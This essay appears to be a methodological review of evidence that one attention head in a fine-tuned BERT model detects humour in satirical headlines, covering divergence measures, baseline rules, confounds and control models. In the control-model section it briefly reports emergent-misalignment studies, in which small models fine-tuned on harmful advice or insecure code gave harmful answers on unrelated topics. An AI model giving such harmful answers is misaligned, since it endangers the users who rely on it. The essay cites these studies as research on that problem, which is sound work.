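In an invented three-token input, one token distributes its attention as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) before fine-tuning and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) afterwards. The average is (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). For the first list, the sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193. For the second, it is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) = −0.183 + 0.376 = 0.193. The two sums are equal here, but not in general. Adding half of each sum gives a divergence of about 0.19 nats, a little over a quarter of the maximum.

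A head produces one such list for every token in the headline, including [CLS] and [SEP], and these lists form the rows of its attention map. To compare a head in two models, the researchers gave both models the same headline, calculated the divergence between matching rows, and averaged over all rows and then over the test set. They also averaged over the 12 heads in each layer to get one figure per layer.

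The earlier finding that fine-tuning changed attention more in deeper layers is based on this measure. The jump at layer 10 was in BERT-1S. However, the measure includes any change in attention, whether or not it is related to humour. A head that moved all its attention from [SEP] to [CLS] in every headline would score close to the maximum.

The researchers therefore also compared the two headlines of a pair within one model. If a head treats funny and serious text alike, its attention map should hardly change when "museum" replaces "jail". Some change is inevitable, because the new word has a different vector and so different queries and keys. BERT before fine-tuning is the baseline, since its maps also change with the words but nobody has trained it to detect humour.

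This comparison only works if both headlines have the same number of tokens, because the divergence matches entries by position. In the headline about General Motors, if each word is one token and [CLS] is position 1, "disposable" is in position 9, "car" in position 10 and [SEP] in position 11. Once the player deletes "disposable", "car" moves to position 9 and [SEP] to position 10. The calculation would then compare attention to "disposable" with attention to "car", and attention to "car" with attention to [SEP], leaving the longer headline's [SEP] without a counterpart. Because [SEP] often gets most of a head's attention, the result could be large even if the head had treated both headlines in the same way.

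*Laughing Heads* therefore leaves out pairs of unequal length. This excludes most deletions, which made up about a third of edits in the first release, as well as changes such as "God" to "Bob Dylan". It also excludes some single-word replacements, because BERT may split one of the two words into pieces. In most of the remaining pairs, a player swapped one word for another. Even in pairs of equal length, the words may not line up, because a player could delete a word in one place and insert one elsewhere.

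In the remaining pairs, the difference between funny and serious headlines grew with depth, especially in the last three layers. This difference was significantly larger in both fine-tuned models than in BERT before fine-tuning. It was largest in BERT-1S, where it again jumped at layer 10.

*Laughing Heads* attributes both jumps mostly to head 10-6. This head would have to change a lot to produce them, because a head's divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats, so one head out of 12 can add at most about 0.06 to its layer's average. The appendix supports the claim with a grid of all 144 heads in which head 10-6 stands out. However, according to the caption, the grid compares BERT before and after fine-tuning, while according to the accompanying text, it compares funny and serious headlines, so it is unclear which comparison the grid shows.

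Neither comparison shows which token gained a head's attention. Swapping P and Q, or reordering the tokens the same way in both lists, doesn't change the formula's result. In the three-token example, the divergence would be 0.19 whether the token that lost most of its attention was [SEP], "the" or the funny word. A large divergence at head 10-6 therefore shows that the head's attention differs between the two headlines, but the joke may not be the reason.

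### Four averages for each head

To see where the attention went, the researchers calculated four averages for every head in BERT-1S:

| | The part that the player changed | The rest of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| Funny headline | (a) attention to the modified token | (b) attention to the other tokens |
| Serious headline | (c) attention to the replacement token | (d) attention to the other tokens |

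When a player changed several adjacent words, the researchers treated them as one unit. They plotted each of the four averages as a grid of 12 layers by 12 heads, all on the same colour scale.

A high value for (a) could come from a head that attends more to the end of the headline, whatever word is there. Comparing (a) with (b) does not rule this out, because the other tokens are less often at the end. But such a head should attend just as much to the replacement token, so (c) should also be high.

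Comparing only (a) with (c) is not enough either. Fine-tuning moved some attention in both models from [CLS] and [SEP] to ordinary words, especially the last one. If a head shifts attention this way mainly for funny headlines, the modified token gains attention along with all the other words. Comparing (b) with (d) shows whether this has happened.

All four averages can be combined into one number:

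contrast = (a − b) − (c − d)

The first bracket is the extra attention that the modified token receives compared with its neighbours. The second is the same quantity for the replacement token. *Laughing Heads* does not calculate this contrast. It presents the four grids side by side and compares them by eye. The following heads and their values are invented:

| Invented head | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) | Contrast |
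|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the funny word | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Attends to the last word | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Gives all words more attention in funny headlines | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Attends to the last word, and gives all words more attention in funny headlines | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The humour head and the last-word head have the same values for (a) and (b), so funny headlines alone cannot distinguish them. Serious headlines can, because only the last-word head keeps its high value on them. The third head gives the modified token twice as much attention as the replacement token, but it does the same for every other word, and its contrast is 0.

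The last head shows why subtraction alone is not enough. Its contrast is positive even though its attention does not depend on which word is funny. It always gives the last word four times as much attention as the others, and it gives words twice as much attention in total in funny headlines. Its ratios a/b and c/d are therefore both 4, whereas for the humour head a/b is 6 and c/d is only 1.2. A convincing humour head should have both a positive contrast and a higher a/b than c/d.

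In the grids for BERT-1S, head 10-6 stands out only in (a), where it attends strongly to the modified part of funny headlines. Of the other three grids, (c) is the most informative, because a head that had learned to look at a certain position or word class should have been active there too. The pattern also held when the researchers used only the high-quality pairs, so it does not depend on headlines that players had failed to make serious.

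The pairs counted in (a) and (c) don't match exactly. When a player deletes a word, the funny headline has a modified token but the serious one has no replacement token, so the pair can count towards (a) but not (c). Deleted words may differ from replaced ones; for instance, they may more often be adjectives in the middle of a headline. Restricting all four averages to one-for-one replacements would remove this mismatch.

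Even then, "jail" and "museum" probably differ in how predictable they are as well as in how funny they are. Players wanted a headline that would pass as real news, so they will usually have replaced a word with a more predictable one. A head that attended to any unexpected word could therefore produce the same four averages as one that attended to jokes.

### How often head 10-6 picks the right word

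Average attention weights don't clearly show how well a head finds the joke, so *Laughing Heads* also treats head 10-6 as a simple detector. For each funny headline, it checks whether the token that receives the most attention from the head is the one the player changed. It uses only pairs with a single changed token, because otherwise there would be several right answers.

The head picked the modified token in 37% of cases. A random pick would be right in 8%, about what one would expect with twelve tokens. The head is nearly five times as accurate as chance and about three times as accurate as the best simple rule the researchers tried. If a third of the 1,867 test pairs differ by one edit, as in the first release, the 37% figure rests on roughly 600 headlines and has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, far too small to account for the gap.

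In the other 63% of cases, the head gave the most attention to a different token. Some of these may not be errors, because there is often more than one way to remove a joke. A player could make "City opens new art jail" serious by changing "jail" to "museum" or by deleting "art", but only the change that one player made counts as correct. A fairer upper limit than 100% would be how often two players who edit the same headline change the same word.

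*Laughing Heads* calls the result particularly striking because BERT-1S was never given the headlines in pairs, so no training example showed that "jail" was the only difference between two sentences. The model could also have spread information about the joke's location over many heads, and the researchers had no particular reason to expect so much of it in one.

The way the training data was made makes this result less surprising. BERT-1S was trained on both halves of each pair, as separate examples. If "City opens new art jail" was in the training set with the label funny, so was "City opens new art museum" with the label serious. Words that players left alone therefore occur about equally often with each label, so their effects on attention largely cancel out, as described earlier for "the". In ordinary data, a word like "city" might be more common in serious headlines, and the model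 could use it as a clue. Here, training should push attention toward the words that players changed. A model trained on jokes and news from separate sources might not develop such a head, even if it reached a higher accuracy.

### What the averages leave out

The attention a token receives is a column average, so it does not show which tokens gave that attention. In an invented headline of 11 tokens, the funny word might receive 0.20 on average because every token gives it 0.20 of its attention, or because two tokens give it all of theirs and the other nine give it about 0.02 each.

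The first head would add a little of the funny word's value vector at every position, while the second would send nearly all the information to two positions. If one of those is [CLS], the information has a short route to the prediction. If both are ordinary words, the heads in layers 11 and 12 still have to move it to [CLS]. Plotting the attention from [CLS] separately from that of the other tokens would help distinguish these cases.

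Averaging over headlines also hides how much a head's attention varies between them. A head that gives the modified token 0.20 in every headline has the same average as one that gives it 0.60 in a third of headlines and nothing in the rest. We can't tell from the 37% figure which of these head 10-6 is closer to, because it records only whether the modified token came first, not by how much. The head might be reliable for some kinds of joke and useless for others. The researchers report the model's accuracy for each type of humour, and a similar breakdown for the head could show whether it responds to, say, impossible events but not to bad intentions.

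The appendix to *Laughing Heads* shows how head 10-6 distributes its attention in individual headlines, such as "Cancer victim given second chance at death". The examples come only from headlines where the head found the modified token, so they don't show what it attends to when it fails. They also show only the total attention each token received, not which tokens it came from.

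## What else could the head be responding to?

The word a player changed differs from the rest of the headline in ways other than being funny. It often comes late in the headline and is usually a noun. It may be unexpected in its context, or it may be a word such as "sex" or "death" that is more common in jokes than in serious headlines. A head that responds to any of these features will find some of the jokes without responding to humour.

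### Rules a head must beat

One way to test a clue is to turn it into a rule, apply the rule to the same sentences and compare its score with the head's. Clark and colleagues did this for heads that follow grammatical relations. They gave BERT sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with the relations already marked, and counted how often the word that received the most attention from a head was the right one. For each relation, they compared the best head with the best fixed-offset rule, which always picks the word a set distance away. For direct objects, the best offset was two words to the left, which finds the verb in "opens a museum" but not in "opens a new museum". Three of their results are:

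| Relation | Best head | Best fixed-offset rule |
|---|---|---|
| From "the" or "a" to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| From a direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| From a noun to the noun it modifies ("oil" to "drilling") | 70.4% | 70.2% |

A head that always attended to the next word, a fixed offset of one, would also score 70.4% on compound nouns, so that score alone doesn't show that a head specialises in them. The head for direct objects scores more than twice as high as the corresponding fixed-offset rule, so such a rule can't explain its behaviour.

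*Laughing Heads* makes the same kind of comparison for head 10-6, using headlines in which a player changed a single token:

| How to pick the token | Picks the modified token |
|---|---|
| At random | 8% |
| Least likely token according to GPT-2 | 10% |
| Part of speech that players edit most | 11% |
| Last token | 12% |
| Most attention from head 10-6 | 37% |

The last-token rule scores lower than expected, given how often players changed the last phrase. But that phrase can be several words long, and the joke may not be in its final word, as with "new disposable car". If the test covers roughly 600 headlines, as estimated earlier, each rule's score has a margin of error of about ±2.5 points, so the three rules are hard to tell apart and the GPT-2 rule may be no better than chance.

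A head could also combine clues, for instance by attending to the last noun. We can use each rule's score to work out how much its clue raises the odds that a token is the modified one. If the clues were independent, multiplying these increases would give a token with all three clues roughly a 20% chance of being the modified one, and many headlines contain no such token. Clues can interact, and a head could draw finer distinctions than these rules do, but 20% is only about half of what head 10-6 achieves.

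### The argument from serious headlines

*Laughing Heads* has a second argument against simple explanations, based on how little attention the head gives to the replacement token. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. A head that follows a surface feature attends to any token with that feature, whether the headline is funny or serious.
2. The replacement token in the serious headline has the same surface features as the modified token in the funny one.
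3. Such a head would therefore attend about equally to both.
4. Head 10-6 attends much more to the modified token.
5. So head 10-6 does not follow a surface feature.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is true only of some features. That premise holds for position whenever a player swaps one word for another, so the argument rules out a head that only attends to the end of the headline.

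It mostly holds for word class too. West and Horvitz found that 97% of edits to a single phrase were substitutions, and players usually replaced one noun phrase with another. Some substitutions do change the type of noun. One player turned "Local bar comes out as gay" into "NFL star comes out as gay", and a head that attended to ordinary nouns but not to names might treat the two differently. Such cases seem too few to explain the whole pattern.

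Comparing a funny headline with its serious version doesn't rule out surprise or vocabulary. A player who makes a headline serious usually removes the odd or rude word, so a head that responded to either would also be less active on the serious version.

### Surprise

According to the incongruity theory of humour, a joke sets up an expectation and then violates it. If that is right, the funny word should often be the surprising one, but the GPT-2 rule found the funny word only 10% of the time.

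GPT-2 may be a poor measure of this kind of surprise, because it predicts each word only from the words before it. In "Conservation group condemns waterboarding as wasteful", a player changed "waterboarding" to "baths". Condemning waterboarding is not odd, and the headline becomes absurd only at "wasteful". The least likely token may also be a name, since names are hard to predict even in serious news.

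Horvitz and colleagues used a better measure in a program that removes jokes automatically. The program hides each word in turn, and RoBERTa predicts it from the words on both sides. For every position, the program calculates

ratio = P(RoBERTa's best guess) / P(original word)

It then swaps the word that has the highest ratio for the best guess, and repeats this until it has made three swaps. The ratio partly corrects for names, because even the best guess has a low probability where any word would be hard to predict.

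Annotators took 30% of the program's headlines for real news, compared with 33% of those that human players had edited. Replacing surprising words therefore removes humour about as well as the players did. But the program doesn't always choose the same words. In "Obama takes surprise caller during weekly radio address", one player just deleted "surprise", whereas the program produced "Panama takes in migrants during weekly radio address". Its headlines were also less useful for training, as a RoBERTa classifier trained on them scored 62.7%, ten points less than one trained on the players' versions. A fairer test would use surprise to pick one word per headline and score those picks on the same headlines as head 10-6.

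*Laughing Heads* also tested surprise more directly. It replaced the funny word with a random one and measured how much attention head 10-6 paid to it. The random word drew 60% as much attention as the original.

Neither simple account of the head easily explains this. If the head responded only to jokes, a random word should draw little attention, much like an ordinary replacement token. If it responded only to how surprising a word is, a random word should draw at least as much attention as the original, because it will usually fit the headline worse than a word chosen by a comedy writer.

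Surprise, as measured by GPT-2, hardly helps to find the joke, yet an arbitrary odd word gets more than half of the head's attention. These results seem to conflict, but a head that responded to misfit, rather than to low probability in general, could produce both. The GPT-2 rule compares all the words in a headline, including names and other words that are unpredictable but normal. The random-word test keeps the position fixed and changes only how well the word fits.

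Some of the 60% may come from accidental jokes, because a random word will sometimes be funny in its new place. The figure also doesn't show whether most random words drew a moderate amount of attention or some drew a lot and others almost none. I would still be surprised if misfit played no part. Putting random words into other positions in serious headlines would help to settle this. If the head responds to misfit, it should attend to the odd word in any position.

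### The vocabulary of satire

Head 10-6 may have learned which words are typical of satirical headlines, especially crude or violent ones, and the evidence does less to rule this out than the other explanations. Such a head would attend to "sex" rather than "golf" in the headline about Tiger Woods, and could do so without detecting what makes the headline funny. BERT-1S could easily have learned such words, because training on both versions of each headline pushes attention toward the words that players changed.

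Other humour models do seem to use such clues. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This joke is [MASK]*, traced models' predictions to influential training examples and found that the models could rely on offence to detect humour when applied to new data. Horvitz and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets that mixed English and Hindi, then gave it funny tweets from which GPT-4 had removed the joke. It correctly labelled only 23% of them as not funny, apparently because it relied on superficial features that survived the edit. Because its headlines are paired, BERT-1S can't rely on words that survive an edit, but it could still rely on words that players remove.

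A head that only detected crude and grim words could come close to head 10-6's score. Among the 254 pairs that West and Horvitz sorted by type of contrast, 10% contrasted violence with its absence, 9% life with death, and 7% obscene with inoffensive. Together, these make up at most 26% of the pairs. If a head always found the right word in them and picked the last token in all other headlines, it would be right in about 26% + 0.12 × 74% = 35% of cases, which is within the margin of error of head 10-6's 37%. This estimate is generous, because some pairs belong to more than one type and no head would find every such word. Still, the score alone can't rule out that head 10-6 is just responding to crude and grim words.

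If crude words were BERT-1S's main clue, it should have done better on headlines from obscene pairs than on headlines in general, but it did worse. This result is for the whole model, though, and does not show what head 10-6 attended to.

The paired headlines cannot settle what a head is responding to. For example, a player changed "Russian officials promise low death toll for Olympics" to "Russian officials promise low highway toll for Olympics". "Death" and "highway" are both nouns in the same position, and "highway" is probably less predictable because "death toll" is a stock phrase. A head that attends to "death" but not to "highway" is therefore unlikely to be responding to position, word class or surprise. It could still be responding either to the joke that officials are making promises about how many people will die, or just to a grim word.

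To separate these two possibilities, one needs the same word in a serious context. An invented example is "Russian officials report low death toll after flood", where "death" is again the fifth of eight words. Different heads should respond as follows:

| What the head attends to | "death" in the joke | "highway" in the serious version | "death" in the flood headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position or word class | High | High | High |
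| Unexpected words | Low | High | Low |
| Grim words | High | Low | High |
| The joke | High | Low | Low |

Only the last column separates a grim-word head from a humour head. One headline would prove little, but existing data would allow a large-scale test. West and Horvitz have published the game's full database, which also contains real news headlines. Researchers could take words that players removed from satirical headlines, find the same words in serious headlines, and compare the attention each word receives in the two settings.

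Another test would use funny words that never appeared in training. If head 10-6 still found them about 37% of the time, it could not be relying on a memorised list. The test would have to keep all versions of a satirical headline in the same part of the data. Horvitz and colleagues did this when they split their own data, and kept only one serious version of each satirical headline.

Leaving out individual words would not be enough, however, because BERT gives words with similar meanings similar vectors. A head that learned to attend to "murder" in training would probably also attend to "slaughter". A stricter version would fine-tune the model without a whole category, such as all jokes about death and violence, and then test it on that category. A head that had learned only about grim words should fail. If the head succeeded, it would have to be using something that those jokes share with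 the others.

### The same head on different data

All the evidence about head 10-6 comes from headlines in *The Onion* and edited versions of them. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how relying on a single source of text can mislead researchers. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied neurons rather than attention heads, in a BERT-base model without fine-tuning. They used "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in the final [CLS] vector. To learn what a neuron represents, they collected the ten sentences that gave it the highest values and looked for something the sentences had in common.

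On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to represent song titles, because its top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences described events and began with a date. On novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each pattern was clear, so using only one of these sources would have given a convincing but incomplete account of the neuron.

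Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of the 25 neurons examined, compared with 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Random directions in the vector space, which combine many neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns about as often as single neurons did.

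Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, and each dataset occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together, and so similar, even if the direction has no single meaning. In another dataset, a different cluster lies furthest along the same direction. They advise researchers to test an interpretation on several datasets.

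The evidence for head 10-6 is better than a list of top sentences. The players determined which word counted as correct, so nobody had to look for a pattern after seeing what the head attended to. But relying on one dataset is still a problem, because the funny word in these headlines is also the word that players removed and often a word typical of *The Onion*. A second dataset is useful if it separates these properties.

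Hossain, Krumm and Gamon (2019) describe a good candidate, the Humicroedit dataset, in *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair*. They took about 5,000 real headlines from 25 news sources and paid people to make them funny by replacing one noun, verb or named entity with a single word. This produced 15,095 edited headlines. Five judges rated each from 0 (not funny) to 3 (funny).

The editing goes in the opposite direction from Unfun.me. Journalists wrote the serious headlines, and editors put in the funny word. If head 10-6 had only learned the habits of *The Onion*'s writers, it should do badly on these headlines. Every edit is a replacement, so each headline has one right answer and no deletions complicate the comparison.

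The dataset also makes crude or violent words less helpful for spotting the joke. Hossain and colleagues told editors to avoid profanity, toilet humour and crude sexual references, although some sexual words got through. The original headlines also contain many grim words that have nothing to do with the joke. For example, one editor changed "truck" to "mime", giving "Swedish prosecutor says mime attack suspect has not spoken". A head that responds to violent words should attend to "attack" here, while a head that responds to jokes should attend to "mime".

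The ratings can help separate humour from surprise, because many edits are odd without being funny. Changing "soldiers" to "rabbits" in a report of four deaths scored 0, while the mime edit scored 2.4. If head 10-6 attends equally to both, it is probably responding to surprise.

Different edits of the same headline allow an even closer comparison. *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (Hossain, Krumm and colleagues, 2020) reports on a competition in which programs had to pick the funnier of two such edits. In a headline about technology companies saving billions from a tax bill, one editor changed "billions" to "pennies" and another changed it to "puppies". Judges rated "pennies" funnier, at 2.2 against 1.0, but all of the top 20 programs chose "puppies", which is further in meaning from "billions". In general, the programs seemed to detect mainly incongruity, and they tended to fail when the less incongruous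 edit was funnier. Many used BERT or similar models, so head 10-6 may have the same limitation.

Testing the head on Humicroedit would mean giving its headlines to BERT-1S without training the model on them. Humicroedit's editors reused a small vocabulary, and the competition's organisers noted that many highly rated headlines contained both "Trump" and "hair". A model could learn such habits from training on this data, but not from training only on Unfun.me. The simple rules would need to be scored again on Humicroedit, because its editors also preferred to change words near the end.

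A good result on Humicroedit would be strong evidence that the head has learned more than *The Onion*'s vocabulary. A poor result would be harder to interpret, because many of the edits are silly rather than satirical and judges often disagreed about how funny they were. The head might fail because the humour is different or because there is little of it. Using only highly rated headlines would help with the lack of humour. To help with the difference in humour, one could check whether BERT-1S itself can tell the edited headlines from the originals. *You Told Me That Joke Twice* (Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski, 2023) gives some reason to expect that it can. The paper studied how well humour detectors work on new data, and Horvitz and colleagues cite it as finding that models trained on Unfun.me headlines transfer remarkably well. If BERT-1S recognised the jokes in Humicroedit but head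 10-6 did not attend to the inserted words, the head would at most be specialised for *The Onion*.

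## Is the pattern specific to one trained model?

If training on the labels "funny" and "serious" made head 10-6 specialise in jokes, versions of BERT without that training should have no such head. Researchers can check this with control models, which resemble the model under study but did not learn from the signal being tested. They measure the same heads on the same headlines in each model and see whether the pattern also appears in the controls.

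### What each control rules out

A control model can only rule out explanations that would also apply to it, so different controls test different explanations:

| Control model | What it means if this model has the same pattern |
|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | The head was there before |
| BERT trained further at filling in blanks | Any further training produces it |
| BERT fine-tuned on a related task | Learning another task also produces it |
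| BERT fine-tuned on the same texts with arbitrary labels | Any labels on these texts produce it |

BERT before fine-tuning is the easiest control because it needs no further training. It is also important because fine-tuning often builds on what is already there. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified the components that Meta's language model Llama-7B uses to keep track of entities in a text. Versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were better at this but used the same components. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared a small maths model before and after several kinds of further training, and found attention heads that became part of its reasoning only afterwards.

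A change during fine-tuning may have little to do with the task. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) fine-tuned BERT to predict recordings of brain activity. Afterwards, [CLS] attended less to [SEP] in layers 8 and 9. The paper leaves open whether the brain data caused this or whether fine-tuning on any task would have. Later results make the second explanation more likely, since attention to [SEP] also fell in the models that Pande and colleagues fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks, and attention to special tokens fell in both humour models.

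The same doubt applies to a more recent head-by-head comparison. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Perlman, Nijasure and Allan, 2026) studies RankLLaMA, a model that scores how well a document matches a search query. After fine-tuning, attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19, and attention from the document to the query rose in layers 8 to 22. Both changes make sense for search, but a model trained on arbitrary scores for the same queries and documents might also attend more from one to the other. The researchers found similar results in a second model, but it had also learned to judge relevance, so it was not a control. They describe their account as correlational.

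Continuing BERT's original training can test whether further training alone is enough to change a head. *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language* (2019) did this in four runs, and also fine-tuned BERT eight times on each of several tasks. If a head changes in the same way in both groups, the new task is not the reason.

Comparing models fine-tuned on related tasks also shows how broad a head's feature is. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small language model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Each copy also gave harmful answers on unrelated topics. The researchers ranked 368 heads by how strongly they pushed the model's internal state in the direction associated with such answers. Three heads were in the top five in all three models.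 Someone studying only the medical model might have concluded that these heads were specific to medicine.

Haseeb and Tahir also fine-tuned a copy on harmless medical advice. In this copy, they replaced the outputs of the medical model's top five heads with those of the original model, and the copy's preference between good and bad answers hardly changed (from −0.151 to −0.147). They don't think this is enough to show that the heads are specific to misbehaviour.

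A good control should match the model under study in as much as possible except the signal. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), nearly every harmful training set has a matched set with the same prompts, topic and format but different answers. One control model, fine-tuned on secure code, still shifted by 0.275 on the paper's measure of misbehaviour, while no other control exceeded 0.090. According to the paper, part of the shift in the corresponding insecure-code model may therefore come from training on code in general, not from the code being insecure.

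### Head 10-6 in two other models

*Laughing Heads* compares BERT-1S with BERT before fine-tuning and with the paired model, BERT-PS. The appendix shows four grids of average attention for each model, all on one colour scale from 0 to 0.20. In the eight grids for the other two models, each covering 144 heads, no head responded as strongly as head 10-6 in BERT-1S.

The comparison with BERT before fine-tuning makes it unlikely that head 10-6 always attended this strongly to funny words. But the head may already have favoured them over other words, since words can gain attention simply because [CLS] and [SEP] lose it.

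For example, suppose that a head gives 80% of its attention to special tokens before fine-tuning, and that the funny word receives 40% of the rest, a weight of 0.08. If fine-tuning lowers the share of the special tokens to 50% and changes nothing else, the weight of the funny word rises to 0.20. The head now looks like a new specialist on the grid, although the attention left for ordinary words is still divided among them in the same proportions.

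Perlman and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out the token that absorbs most of the attention in their model and dividing attention to the feature by all the remaining attention. For BERT, this would mean leaving out [CLS] and [SEP]. In the example, the corrected figure is 0.40 before and after fine-tuning. Applying this correction to head 10-6 would show whether fine-tuning created its preference for funny words or only made an existing preference visible.

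BERT-PS is an unusual control because it did learn from the humour signal, so finding a laughing head in it would not have counted against the claim that humour training produces one. It has no such head, which suggests that fine-tuning BERT on these headlines is not enough to produce one. BERT-PS still does its own task well, which shows that BERT can learn to recognise jokes without a laughing head.

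The paired task may make it less useful for BERT to single out the funny word. If the classifier in BERT-PS in effect subtracts one headline's score from the other's, the contribution of their shared words largely cancels out. BERT-1S has no second score to subtract, so those words add noise to its decision, and a head that picks out the funny word reduces that noise. This would fit Barnfield and colleagues' result that attention helps by keeping irrelevant tokens from diluting a signal. The explanation is only a possibility, and nobody has tested it on these models.

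The researchers also compare the grids by eye, without a test statistic, and readers can't judge from the shade of a cell how large a difference is or how certain. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers use paired t-tests and call a difference significant only if p is below 0.01. For the grids, they could have calculated the contrast (a − b) − (c − d) for every head in each model and given a margin of error. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports a control in this way for a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. A "placebo" model, fine-tuned on correct advice, differed from the original by 7.5 points on the behaviour measured, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.3 to 18.3, so there may have been no change. The harmful model scored 25.8 points below the placebo model, with an interval from −37.6 to −14.0.

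*Can Pre-trained Language Models Understand Chinese Humor?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how strongly each token influenced a model's output. Before fine-tuning, the most influential tokens were special tokens and punctuation. Afterwards, they included emotionally charged words such as "shout" and "demon". Hiding the three most influential tokens lowered the average accuracy of the fine-tuned models from 92.7% to 53.6%, but that of the original models only from 55.0% to 53.6%. The original models are a weak control for this test because their accuracy was already close to chance and could not fall much further. Attention maps allow a fairer comparison because they don't depend on a working classifier. But neither study includes a model that learned something other than humour from the same texts.

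### Arbitrary labels that a model can learn

Researchers can create a comparison model by training on the same texts with labels unrelated to the feature of interest. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced this idea for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's vectors. A probe that does well may have found the property in the vectors, or may have memorised which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang wanted a baseline that measured memorisation, in addition to the one researchers get by comparing trained models with networks that have random weights.

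In their control task, each distinct word receives one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it in every sentence. "Dog" might always count as a preposition and "run" always as an adjective. Nothing about grammar helps with this task, but a probe can learn it by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task is called selectivity. For two probes on ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT, the results were:

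| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The control task reveals a difference between the two probes, which look equally good on the real tags alone. The second can memorise almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors represent grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends this comparison.

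Labels in a control task must be arbitrary but not completely random. *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent* (2025) reports that when labels for relations between concepts were shuffled across examples, BERT's accuracy stayed near one third, which is chance for three labels. This shows that BERT could not do the original task without real information in the labels. But a model trained on shuffled labels is a poor control for an attention head. If none of its heads specialise, the reason may be that there was no rule to learn. A control model can learn a task in which each word has a fixed label, so the absence of a specialised head there is more informative.

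Control tasks can be misleading, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that used a pre-trained model to give the answers. The probe scored 74.5% on arbitrary tags, which made it look unselective, although other tests in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper suggests that a pre-trained model can itself help to learn arbitrary labels, so a high control score may not come from the probe. This matters less for attention heads, because the whole model is supposed to learn the control task, and researchers compare the behaviour of its heads rather than its scores.

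The best arbitrary labels depend on which shortcut a researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would help it solve a problem. Earlier states were more likely to help, so a probe could have done well by detecting position. The paper therefore gave all states at the same position the same random label. The main remaining suspicion about head 10-6 is that it responds to particular words, which researchers can test with arbitrary labels that depend on word identity.

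### Negation heads before and after fine-tuning

Zhao and Bethard (2020), in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?*, applied control tasks to fine-tuning. They studied negation scope, the part of a sentence that a negation affects. In "and you know not whether for good or ill", the scope is everything except "and". They hypothesised that in some heads, words inside the scope give their largest attention weight to the negation word, here "not", while words outside the scope attend mostly to something else.

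This lets every head act as a classifier without any training. If a word gives its largest weight to "not", the head has classified it as inside the scope. Suppose that "and", "you", "know" and "whether" do so in the example. Three of these four words really are inside the scope, so the head's precision is 3/4. It has found three of the eight words inside the scope, so its recall is 3/8. The F1 score combines the two:

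F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.5, or 50 on the 100-point scale that Zhao and Bethard use. They compared the heads of BERT-base before fine-tuning with two simple rules, using sentences from Sherlock Holmes stories:

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word is inside the scope | 34.0 | 100.0 | 50.7 |
| Best fixed offset (attend to the previous word) | 83.5 | 11.6 | 20.4 |
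| Average head | 49.5 | 5.2 | 9.0 |
| Best head (8-4) | 76.2 | 41.5 | 53.8 |

Head 8-4 scores far above the fixed offset but only 3.1 points above the rule that puts every word inside the scope. However, 76% of the words the head selects are correct, compared with 34% for the rule. Head 8-4 therefore distinguishes between words, which a head that always attended to "not" could not do. The best heads of the other three models in the study, BERT-large and two sizes of RoBERTa, scored between 31.1 and 41.0, below the rule.

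Zhao and Bethard then checked whether head 8-4 just responds to how close a word is to the negation. They fitted a regression that predicts the attention from each word to the negation word, using whether the word is inside the scope and how far away it is. The variation in attention that each variable explains when the other is already in the model was 207.7 for scope and 1.5 for distance, so distance explains very little of what the head does. The coefficients were 0.310 for scope and 0.043 for distance, but these are hard to compare directly because scope is a yes-or-no variable while distance can take many values.

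The results so far describe BERT before fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT-base on 662 examples to label each word as inside or outside the negation scope. For a control task, they used the same text but randomly assigned each distinct word to be always "inside" or always "outside", in roughly the real proportions. They trained ten models on each task. The models learned both tasks, averaging an F1 of 92.8 on negation and 95.9% accuracy on the control task for words seen in training. The control models scored only 35.4 when tested on negation, so they had learned essentially nothing about it.

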